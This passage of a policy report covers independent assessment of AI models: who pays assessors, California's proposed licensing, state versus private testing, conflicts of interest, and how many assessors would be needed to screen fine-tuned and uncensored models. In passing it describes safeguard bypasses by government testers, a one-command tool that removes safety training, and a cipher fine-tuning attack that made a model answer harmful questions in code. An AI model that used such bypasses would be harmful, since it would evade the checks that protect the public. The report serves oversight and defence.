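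The plan also deals with some pressures that don't come from payment. An assessor that works with only one company would have to move on after a set period, as auditors of companies listed in the United Kingdom do. Assessors would have a protected way to report interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

Jefferson Public Radio reports that Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists also favours pooled payment, with governments contributing as well as companies, and that Anthropic has endorsed the idea. Anthropic's support is useful, but the plan needs all the main developers to take part, including those that would rather pay nothing. A voluntary fund would have trouble sanctioning members because they could leave.

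Capital spending is also an awkward basis for the charge. A developer that builds its own data centres spends a lot of capital, while one that rents the same computing power from a cloud company may spend very little. A charge on the total cost of computing would treat them more equally. Rotation has a drawback too, because there are few frontier assessors and a new one may spend months learning how a company's systems work. The fund could reduce this disruption by replacing half of a team at a time.

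### California's November report

California has proposed something closer to the levy with state assignment. Its Government Operations Agency prepared "AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond" with the state's emergency services office and four outside experts, in response to Governor Newsom's September order. The report is dated 16 November, and Newsom released it two days later.

According to *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), the state would set baseline standards instead of leaving them to companies. Developers would also have to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, whereas hiring an IVO is voluntary under SB 813.

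The IVOs would need a licence, which the state could revoke if they weren't independent or expert enough. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, citing Anadolu Agency, says they would turn the state's standards into tests, assess developers continuously and give regulators their findings without redactions. The unredacted findings would let at least one public body read the kind of evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's October assessment, though that body would also become an attractive target for thieves.

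The report is more cautious about who should choose the assessor. CalMatters says it recommends only that California "consider" having officials assign auditors to AI companies instead of letting the companies hire their own. This is unfortunate, because a licensed IVO hired by its clients would still have to please them. The threat of losing its licence would discourage gross failures, but it probably wouldn't counter the soft pressure that Saurous described.

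Companies would pay the proposed surcharge on top of their auditors' fees, but the money would go to CalCompute, a planned public cloud service meant to widen access to AI, rather than to the auditors. If the rate were 10%, for example, a developer that bought a $1 million audit would pay another $100,000 to CalCompute. The surcharge would therefore add slightly more to the price of a thorough audit than to that of a superficial one, which a charge based on the developer's size wouldn't do. But if CalCompute gave assessors computing time, they would depend less on free credits from developers.

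Other recommendations would help assessors indirectly. Whistleblower protections would extend to contractors and former employees, and developers would have to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. The state could also order the immediate shutdown of a model that posed an imminent threat of catastrophe, with judicial review afterwards.

The report deals only with catastrophic risk, which California law defines as a single event that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in theft or property damage through a cyberattack or an autonomous system. It doesn't cover harms such as discrimination or damage to children's mental health. Some of its co-authors argue that a system of credentialed auditors would make it easier to test for these harms later.

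None of this is law, and most of it needs the legislature's approval. Newsom said on 23 November that his administration had drafted legislation (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). He thinks the next administration would otherwise need another five or six months (KALW, *Newsom lays out some goals for last six weeks in office*, 2026). On 2 December, Wolffe reported that Newsom was also planning an executive order so that agencies could start preparing before the laws pass (*With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*, 2026).

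The legislature returns on 7 December. Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers. His statement, as CalMatters quotes it, doesn't mention assessors, so it's too early for an assessment firm to hire in expectation of work from California.

### Private assessors or the state

California's proposal would keep assessment in private hands under public supervision. Some critics think a private organisation can't do this job at all. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), the blogger SE Gyges argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic socially, and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. Anthropic's chief executive had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that governments place inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors.

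Gyges wrote this in September, before METR agreed its current terms with Anthropic. Those terms protect METR's right to publish, but they are an agreement between two private organisations, so the objection about authority still applies.

The best argument for private assessors on expertise is that they can offer specialists salaries most governments can't match, and can form a team for one job from several organisations. However, the UK AI Security Institute already has more technical staff than any specialised private assessor, and governments can test classified subjects. Neither private assessors nor governments can easily avoid conflicts of interest. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the British consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have come into contact with the companies during their careers. The same applies to civil servants with that expertise.

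Private assessors can probably change their methods faster than state testers. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, covertly tested four public chatbots in spring 2026. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*, the GAO got past each chatbot's safeguards in less than 12 hours. The public didn't see the report until 18 November, by which time a developer could have replaced its model. But a private assessor can lose months negotiating access, whereas a state tester with legal powers could start at once.

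The GAO's work also shows how a state body can avoid commercial pressure. The GAO chose the companies without an invitation, published an unwelcome result about all four, and had no future contract to lose. Despite this independence, it had to concede to Anthropic that it had run too few trials for statistical significance and couldn't compare the platforms.

State testers face political pressure instead. A government may want to protect a national champion, punish a critical company or hide a flaw that its intelligence agencies find useful. Many people expect Newsom to run for president, and he presented the November report as an answer to Donald Trump's approach. Another governor could use the same powers very differently. If there are several private assessors, capturing one doesn't compromise every assessment, but they can all come under the same pressure if the same few developers control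 their access.

The public may find state testing more legitimate, since voters can remove a government. In a Carnegie survey, about three-quarters of Californians said the government should require testing of advanced models, though this doesn't show who they would want to do it. By contrast, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some assessors for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. People who distrust the movement may ignore these assessors' warnings, even if their measurements are correct. They might also ignore a state agency run by a party they oppose or by another country.

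Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes one possible compromise, in which companies design their own ways of managing risk and government bodies check their claims. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes another, which is to decide separately for each evaluation who should develop it. The paper sets out four arrangements, ranging from development led by government to development by the AI companies themselves, and offers nine criteria for judging who is both capable and suitable.

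Private assessors should probably do most of the work, while the state assigns it, guarantees them access and reads the full results. This would answer Gyges's point about authority, but not the points about staffing and social ties. A government institute should test the classified subjects itself. It should also repeat a random sample of the private assessments, as the researchers did in Gujarat, because officials who have never run such a test will have trouble judging someone else's. If a state can't hire enough people even for that, licensing private assessors may give the public more confidence than is warranted.

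### Disclosure and cooling-off periods

Assessors will have some conflicts of interest under any payment model, and readers need to know about them. METR has disclosed that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and that some people working on one project had close personal relationships with AI company employees. It now has a conflict-of-interest policy that weighs the skills a job needs against possible bias. NPR found that when Anthropic brought in Accenture, neither company's press release acknowledged the possible conflict from their other business together.

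Voluntary disclosure can make the more candid organisation look worse, so all assessors should have to answer the same questions. The AEF-1 standard tries to ensure this for the evaluators that adopt it. An assessor should disclose the percentage of its income that comes from each developer, the normal price of any computing it receives for free, its staff's shares in AI companies, and any personal ties or job offers. Disclosure isn't enough for the most serious conflicts. Someone whose partner runs a developer's safety team shouldn't assess that developer, even if the report mentions the relationship.

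Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move in either direction between AI companies and auditors. California's AB 1405 has a 12-month rule for some former employees of a client. But Koivula and Tlaie point out that former employees often hold shares they can't sell for a while, so a time limit may not be enough. A better rule would also keep them off assessments of their former employer until they had sold the shares.

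Such rules take people away from a very small field. If five of an assessor's 25 technical staff had left the same developer in the past year, the assessor could not use a fifth of its team to assess that developer, though they could still do other work. For staff moving from an assessor to a developer, the ban could apply only to those who led an assessment and only to jobs at the company they assessed. The fund or the state could pay them during the ban, since few engineers will accept a year without an income.

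### The right to publish

If a developer ignores a critical finding, an assessor that can't publish it has little influence. The contract should give the developer a fixed period, perhaps ten working days, to correct factual errors and request redactions. After that, the assessor should be free to publish. If they disagree about whether something is a genuine secret, someone neither side pays should decide, and the report should mention every disputed redaction.

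Small assessors can't easily negotiate such terms one at a time with companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Brundage and colleagues therefore want standard terms, which would also stop companies from shopping around for the most agreeable auditor. The evaluators' open letter suggests that developers give several groups the same access as their own safety staff. If one group left out a serious problem, another might still report it. Siegel-Singh adds that evaluators should share their results so that others can judge their work.

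Some findings, such as a working method for getting past a safeguard, shouldn't be published until the developer has fixed the problem. Giving the regulator a full copy of the findings is especially valuable in these cases, because then the developer isn't the only one that knows how long the fix takes.

### How lost independence shows

In Gujarat, auditors hired by the factories tended to report readings just below the legal limit. An official could look for the same pattern in AI assessments. Suppose a developer promises extra safeguards for models that score above 50 on a test of dangerous skills, and a suspicious number of its models score 47, 48 or 49. Someone else should then rerun the tests, because the developer may have stopped training just below the threshold, or the assessor may have stopped looking for further dangerous skills.

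The official could also compare an assessor's findings across clients. Suppose the assessor reports a serious problem in 4 of 40 assessments that the developer paid for and in 12 of 40 that a donor or regulator paid for. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about one time in 20. The two groups of models might differ, so this wouldn't prove that the assessor favours developers who pay it. Random assignment would make the comparison much fairer.

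Another bad sign is a developer withdrawing access after an assessor criticises it. A regulator should ask each developer which assessors it stopped working with in the past two years and when, then compare those dates with the dates of the assessors' reports. A developer may have a good reason for ending one relationship, such as a security lapse. But if it dropped three assessors soon after each published something unfavourable, the remaining assessors probably realise that they could lose access for criticising it too.

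## Planning capacity when the workload is uncertain

Whoever funds the assessors also has to decide how many to fund, and nobody knows how much work there will be in three years. Gruetzemacher, Kumar and Kilian (2024), in *Envisioning a Healthy and Thriving Ecosystem for Assessment of Foundation Models*, suggested that research on fine-tuned models could warn assessors of rising demand or a need for other methods. There is still no reliable forecast, but a planner can do a simple calculation and repeat it whenever one of the numbers changes.

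### The calculation

For each class of model, multiply the number of models by the assessments each one needs in a year and by the expert hours per assessment. Then add the classes together and divide by the hours one assessor can spend on assessments in a year:

Assessors needed = total of (models × assessments a year × hours each) ÷ productive hours per assessor

The inputs below are illustrative unless a source is given.

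Suppose 12 developers each release six frontier models a year, and each release takes 1,500 hours to assess, which is within the range of 120 to 4,200 hours for the four cases from 2026. The assessments would take 108,000 hours a year. A full-time assessor works about 2,000 hours a year but might have only 1,400 left for assessments after training, meetings and repairing old tests, so the work would need about 77 people.

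Each modified model takes less time to assess, but there are far more of them. If 5,000 models need 40 hours each, the work takes 200,000 hours, or 143 people. If the number of models doubles three times, to 40,000, the work takes 1,143 people, several times the few hundred frontier specialists worldwide.

Three doublings could take nearly eight years. *Learning From the Best* (2026) counted 2,669,509 public models on Hugging Face on 28 February, and by late October there were about 3.19 million. At that rate, the total doubles roughly every two and a half years.

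The number of models of some kinds can grow much faster. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) tracked "uncensored" models, whose makers have removed the safety training. Until late 2025, making one usually required some knowledge of how a model works internally. Then a free tool called Heretic made it possible with a single command. Over the next four and a half months, people published about 338 new uncensored models a month, up from about 89 a month before.

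Raw model counts can also overstate the work. Han and Takahashi began with about 2,700 models that uploaders had labelled as derived from four small base models, and keyword filtering cut this to about 1,300. 10a Labs found 3,471 original uncensored models and 8,164 compressed copies. Counting every copy as a separate job would more than triple the estimated workload.

A quick screen saves far more time than a more accurate count of the models. Suppose a one-hour check clears 95% of the 40,000 models, and the other 2,000 get the full 40 hours, including the screening hour. The total falls from 1.6 million hours to 118,000, and 84 people can do the work instead of 1,143.

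### What the screen gets wrong

The drawback of this saving is that some dangerous models will pass the screen. If 1% of the 40,000 models are dangerous and the screen catches 80% of those, 80 of the 400 dangerous models will pass.

| | Flagged for review | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous** | 320 | 80 | 400 |
| **Harmless** | 1,680 | 37,920 | 39,600 |
| **Total** | 2,000 | 38,000 | 40,000 |

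Eighty dangerous models get through, and 84% of the flagged models are false alarms.

A planner can roughly estimate the cost by using an hourly rate from another inspection field. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which charges licence holders for time spent on inspections as well as paperwork, set its professional rate at $337 an hour for 2026. At that rate, full reviews of all 40,000 models would cost about $539 million, compared with about $40 million if assessors screen them first. Even if full reviews caught every dangerous model, the extra $499 million would catch only 80 more, at about $6.2 million each.

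Whether that is worthwhile depends on what "dangerous" means. It would easily be justified for a model that could help someone start an epidemic, but clearly not for one that writes offensive poems.

The assumed 1% is plausible. 10a Labs found 12,360 repositories connected with removing safety training, about 0.5% of the models on Hugging Face at the time. But an uncensored model isn't necessarily capable of serious harm, and the Hugging Face total includes many small models that only classify images or text, so the share among capable language models could be much higher or lower.

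Many of these models are easy to find because their makers advertise them. 10a Labs searched mainly for telltale words in several languages, and also reviewed everything published by 15 prolific producers. It found 17,727 candidates, and an AI model classified about 70% of them as relevant. That is well above the 16% in the example, so a search like this should come before any expensive test, although it will miss models whose makers don't mention the change.

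#### A screen with measured error rates

*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) tests an automated screen for developers' fine-tuning services. An AI agent reads the customer's training data, questions the model before and after fine-tuning, and gives a risk score from 0 to 10. The developer decides which scores should block the model.

They tested it on eight models fine-tuned to misbehave and five harmless ones, auditing each model 20 times. The malicious training data was hard to spot. In one case, the customer had taught the model a cipher so that it would answer dangerous questions only in code. The agent learned the cipher from the training examples, asked a question in it and decoded the harmful reply.

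With all its tools, the agent caught 56.2% of the malicious cases when the score threshold allowed a 1% false-alarm rate, and 60.1% when it allowed a 5% rate. Applying these rates to the 40,000 models gives the following results.

| False-alarm rate | Dangerous models caught | Dangerous models missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 225 | 175 | 396 |
| 5% | 240 | 160 | 1,980 |

Loosening the threshold from 1% to 5% would add about 1,600 reviews and catch only about 16 more dangerous models. Reviewing 1,600 of the cleared models at random would catch about seven dangerous ones, so the looser threshold beats chance. But each extra dangerous model it catches takes about 100 more reviews, or nearly a year's work for three assessors, which is worth it only if the models could do serious harm.

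These rates are weak evidence. A 1% false-alarm rate means one false alarm in 100 audits of the same five harmless models, and another five could give a very different result. Some of the alarms were also partly justified, because harmless training data had slightly weakened a few models' refusals. But the attacks were chosen to be difficult, and the agent used a 2025 model, so a newer one might do better.

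A basic audit, in which the agent only read the data and questioned the models, took several minutes and cost about $1, compared with an average of $120 for the fine-tuning itself. But it caught only 20.3% at a 1% false-alarm rate. When Egler and colleagues had another agent review ten basic audits of each model, that agent caught 49.4% with no false alarms. This presumably costs at least $10 a model, or $400,000 for all 40,000, about what one assessor costs for a year at the nuclear regulator's rate.

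False alarms can also lead people to take warnings less seriously. JFrog (2025), a software security company, examined the models on Hugging Face that one type of scanner had marked "unsafe" because they might contain malicious code, and found that more than 96% were harmless. Scanners had marked over 28,000 models "suspicious", and the company says users had begun to ignore the label. JFrog was promoting its own scanner, and malicious code is a different problem from bad behaviour by a model. Still, reviewers who find nothing in five cases out of six may well start to rush.

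It is hard to measure how many dangerous models a screen misses. In the example, full reviews of 1,000 randomly chosen cleared models would take 29 people a year and find about two dangerous ones. It takes much less work to slip 100 models with known faults into the queue and count how many the screen flags.

### Which inputs matter most

Assessing the 12 developers' releases and screening the 40,000 models would together take about 161 people. The table changes one input at a time and keeps the others fixed.

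| Input | Main estimate | Low value | People needed | High value | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modified models to assess | 40,000 | 5,000 | 88 | 170,000 | 435 |
| Assessments of each modified model | 1 a year | 1 every two years | 119 | 4 a year | 414 |
| Share flagged by the screen | 5% | 1% | 117 | 20% | 329 |
| Productive hours per assessor | 1,400 | 700 | 323 | 1,600 | 141 |
| Hours per frontier release | 1,500 | 120 | 90 | 4,200 | 300 |
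| Hours per full review | 40 | 20 | 133 | 120 | 276 |
| Hours per screen | 1 | 0.1 | 137 | 2 | 189 |

The ranges are partly guesswork, and a wider range has a bigger effect. Even so, the number of models and the frequency of assessment matter most, and whoever writes the rules largely controls both. Without any screen, the total would rise to 1,220 people. Defining the re-assessment triggers clearly would therefore help planners more than negotiating over salaries.

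The figure of 700 productive hours is plausible, given how much other work assessors do. The British and American institutes and the main non-profits could probably give planners the real figure if they recorded their experts' hours.

Hours per assessment aren't fixed either, because they depend on how much access the assessor has. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors, varying each network's size, number of queries and depth of access to the audited model. More queries and a larger network helped more than deeper access when measuring whether a model treated two groups differently. Deep access was decisive, however, for catching a developer who passed off a model's answer to one input as its answer to another.

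A planner can therefore sometimes make up for limited access with more testing, but not when the developer may be cheating. The experiments don't show how much extra staff time this would take, since two of the three tasks used small, simple models and none measured human hours.

### Three futures

**Few changes to closed models.** In this future, businesses rarely fine-tune and instead give a developer's model their own instructions and tools. Assessors examine the 72 frontier releases and spend 120 hours on each of, say, 500 high-stakes systems such as hospital alarms. This work needs 120 people. Many should be able to work inside a developer for months, and the others need security skills or knowledge of a particular trade. They mainly test a safe copy of each customer's system, with invented data. The rules have to define "high-stakes" narrowly, because 10,000 systems instead of 500 would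 raise the total to 934 people.

Businesses use developers' services to make 400,000 private versions of closed models a year. No assessor could examine them all, but the developer can run an automated audit on each version before the customer uses it. If 1% are dangerous and the audit performs as well as the agent with all its tools, it would flag about 6,200 versions, and reviewing those would take 177 people.

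The developer should employ those reviewers, since it earns the fees. Outside assessors would repeat a tenth of the reviews and test the software by planting 200 faulty versions, each taking 20 hours. This work and the frontier releases would together require about 98 outside assessors. Most of the new assessors should be engineers and statisticians who can judge an automated system. The law would have to require the audits, regular reporting of totals, and access for outside assessors. About 1,750 dangerous versions would still pass, so developers would also have to monitor how customers use the versions that pass.

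In the scenario with **many open-weight derivatives**, most businesses and hobbyists modify models that anyone can download. Screening gets harder because the assessor often can't see the training data. In tests by Egler and colleagues, an agent with only a standard set of harmful questions caught 19.4% of malicious models at a 1% false-alarm rate. At that detection rate, 322 of the 400 dangerous models would pass. The assessor does have the weights, which might make up for some of this. Goyal and colleagues found that seeing even one internal layer of a language model greatly improved lie detection.

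Assessors would do better to spend most of their time on the base models. They could fine-tune 20 of these to be as dangerous as possible, spending 1,500 hours on each, and fully review the 1,000 most-used capable derivatives. This work and the frontier assessments would together require 127 people, including specialists in fine-tuning and in biological and cyber risks. They would need secure computers, a search tool for uncensored models and a record of which models are copies.

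Rules are weakest in this scenario. 10a Labs found that copies of a model survive on other accounts and sites after the original disappears, so ordering one uploader to delete it achieves little. But three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies, so a hosting site could learn a lot by asking a few account holders to record where their models came from.

Hosting sites could also require a short safety statement. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) offers a checklist covering whether the maker tested the model after changing it, compared it with the base model, and knows how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards. Some uploaders will lie or leave the statement blank, but a business choosing between two models can avoid one whose statement is blank.

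| Future | Outside assessors with the suggested rules | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Few changes to closed models | 120 | 934, if 10,000 systems count as high-stakes |
| Mass customisation | 98 | 255, if outside assessors review every flagged version |
| Many open-weight derivatives | 127 | 435, if assessors screen 170,000 models and review 5% of them |

The first column depends on the chosen inputs, so small differences within it don't mean much. But it suggests that a planner can start hiring the first hundred or so assessors before knowing which scenario will occur. Deciding which skills to add next is harder.

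### How long people, tools and laws take

There seem to be no published figures on how long it takes to train a competent AI assessor, so the table uses the nearest precedents, including product certification and hiring audits.

| Step | Precedent | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Hire specialists | METR grew from 20 staff to just under 50 | 31 months |
| Prepare a profession | Britain's roadmap to the end of its consortium's first year | About 21 months, before any certificate exists |
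| Certify a security product or process | Common Criteria | 6 to 12 months on average |
| Improve a testing tool | Petri's first release to version 3.0 | 7 months |
| Open a research fund | Britain's £11 million fund for new assurance methods, from announcement to planned opening | 6 to 9 months |
| Bring a law into force | Illinois's audit law, from signature to first duty | Almost 18 months |
| | New York City's hiring audits, from passage to enforcement | At least 18 months |

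An organisation growing at METR's pace doubles its staff about every two years. That would keep up with the recent growth of Hugging Face, but METR has had unusually generous funding, and many assessors couldn't grow as fast. No organisation could have hired quickly enough to handle the sudden jump in uncensored models. In Heretic's first month, people used it to make more than half of the new uncensored models. Of the responses listed, only a better screen could be ready within a few months, and only if someone had already started building it.

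When inspectors can't keep up with their workload, regulators can come to rely on companies to certify their own products, as happened in aviation. Brundage and colleagues describe how the American aviation regulator delegated more and more of its work to manufacturers, until Boeing was certifying 96% of the parts of its 737 MAX itself. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In a survey, 39% of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the regulator reported undue pressure from management. Congress did not limit self-certification until 2020. An AI regulator with too few assessors will face the same temptation to let developers check themselves.

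Product testing is a more encouraging precedent. Brundage and colleagues note that enough demand eventually produced qualified laboratories for thousands of kinds of product. But that took decades. They also warn that asking for more audits than the field can supply encourages auditors to cut corners.

### What to do now

Some steps make sense in all three futures:

- Fund the frontier team, since every future includes the 72 releases.
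- Build one shared screen and a private collection of faulty models to test it.
- Require developers and hosting sites to record each modified model's base, and assessors to record their expert hours.
- Train a reserve of academics. Brundage and colleagues recommend extra training for graduate students and researchers who already have many of the technical skills. If 200 of them each gave two weeks a year, they would add the equivalent of 11 full-time assessors.
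- Provide secure computing. Gruetzemacher and colleagues proposed a national centre with computers cut off from the internet, where developers could safely lodge their weights for research.

A government should also write the law early, because laws take a long time to pass, but let the regulator bring the larger duties into force when an indicator changes. An assessment firm could then anticipate the demand, and wouldn't have to risk hiring staff for a start date that might be delayed, as the EU's was. The regulator should rely on its own figures, not on developers' claims that they can't find assessors.

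There's no reason yet to hire hundreds of reviewers for modified models or to require a full assessment of every fine-tune. The thresholds below are suggestions, and officials should revise them once they have the first year of data.

| Indicator | Who should collect it | Threshold | What to do then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private fine-tuned versions in use | The regulator, from developers' quarterly totals | 100,000, or double the previous year | Require automated audits of every version, with outside checks |
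| New derivatives of the 20 most capable open models, without copies | Hosting sites, with checks by a government institute | Monthly number doubles within three months | Start worst-case tests of those base models and hire fine-tuning specialists |
| New uncensored models | A government institute | Twice the average of the previous six months | Study the tool or method behind the rise and retest the base models |
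| High-stakes systems that use a general-purpose model | Regulators of each industry | 500 | Hire more security testers and subject experts |
| Planted faulty models that the screen catches | Assessors, with results sent to the regulator | Fewer than 70 in 100 | Repair the screen and review more models in full meanwhile |
| False alarms among flagged models | Assessors | More than 90% for a quarter | Repair the screen before hiring more reviewers |
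| Wait for a qualified assessor | An independent watchdog | Median above three months | Fund more training places and delay any new duty |

The threshold for uncensored models would have worked in 2025. Heretic did not appear in the October data, and in November people published about 238 new uncensored models, more than two and a half times the earlier average. An official who looked at annual totals would have noticed the increase much later.

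Releases of major open models may give an even earlier warning. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026) found that surges in new repositories on Hugging Face coincided with such releases. The study covered only repositories containing their own code for loading models, so the pattern may not hold for every kind of derivative. Still, checking uploads weekly after a big release would take very little work.

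Upload counts can also be misleading. 10a Labs found that new applications using uncensored models rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The rise began before Heretic appeared, when a program called Ollama was making such models easier to run. An institute should therefore count applications as well as models, since a model that nobody can easily use is less urgent.

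Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI companies, donors, investors and insurers pay the watchdog to report independently, at least every quarter, on the amount and quality of audit capacity. A government could contribute too, so that the watchdog doesn't depend mainly on the companies whose assessments it counts. Each report should include the number of assessors by skill, the hours they worked and the requests they turned down, so that anyone can redo the calculation with real numbers.
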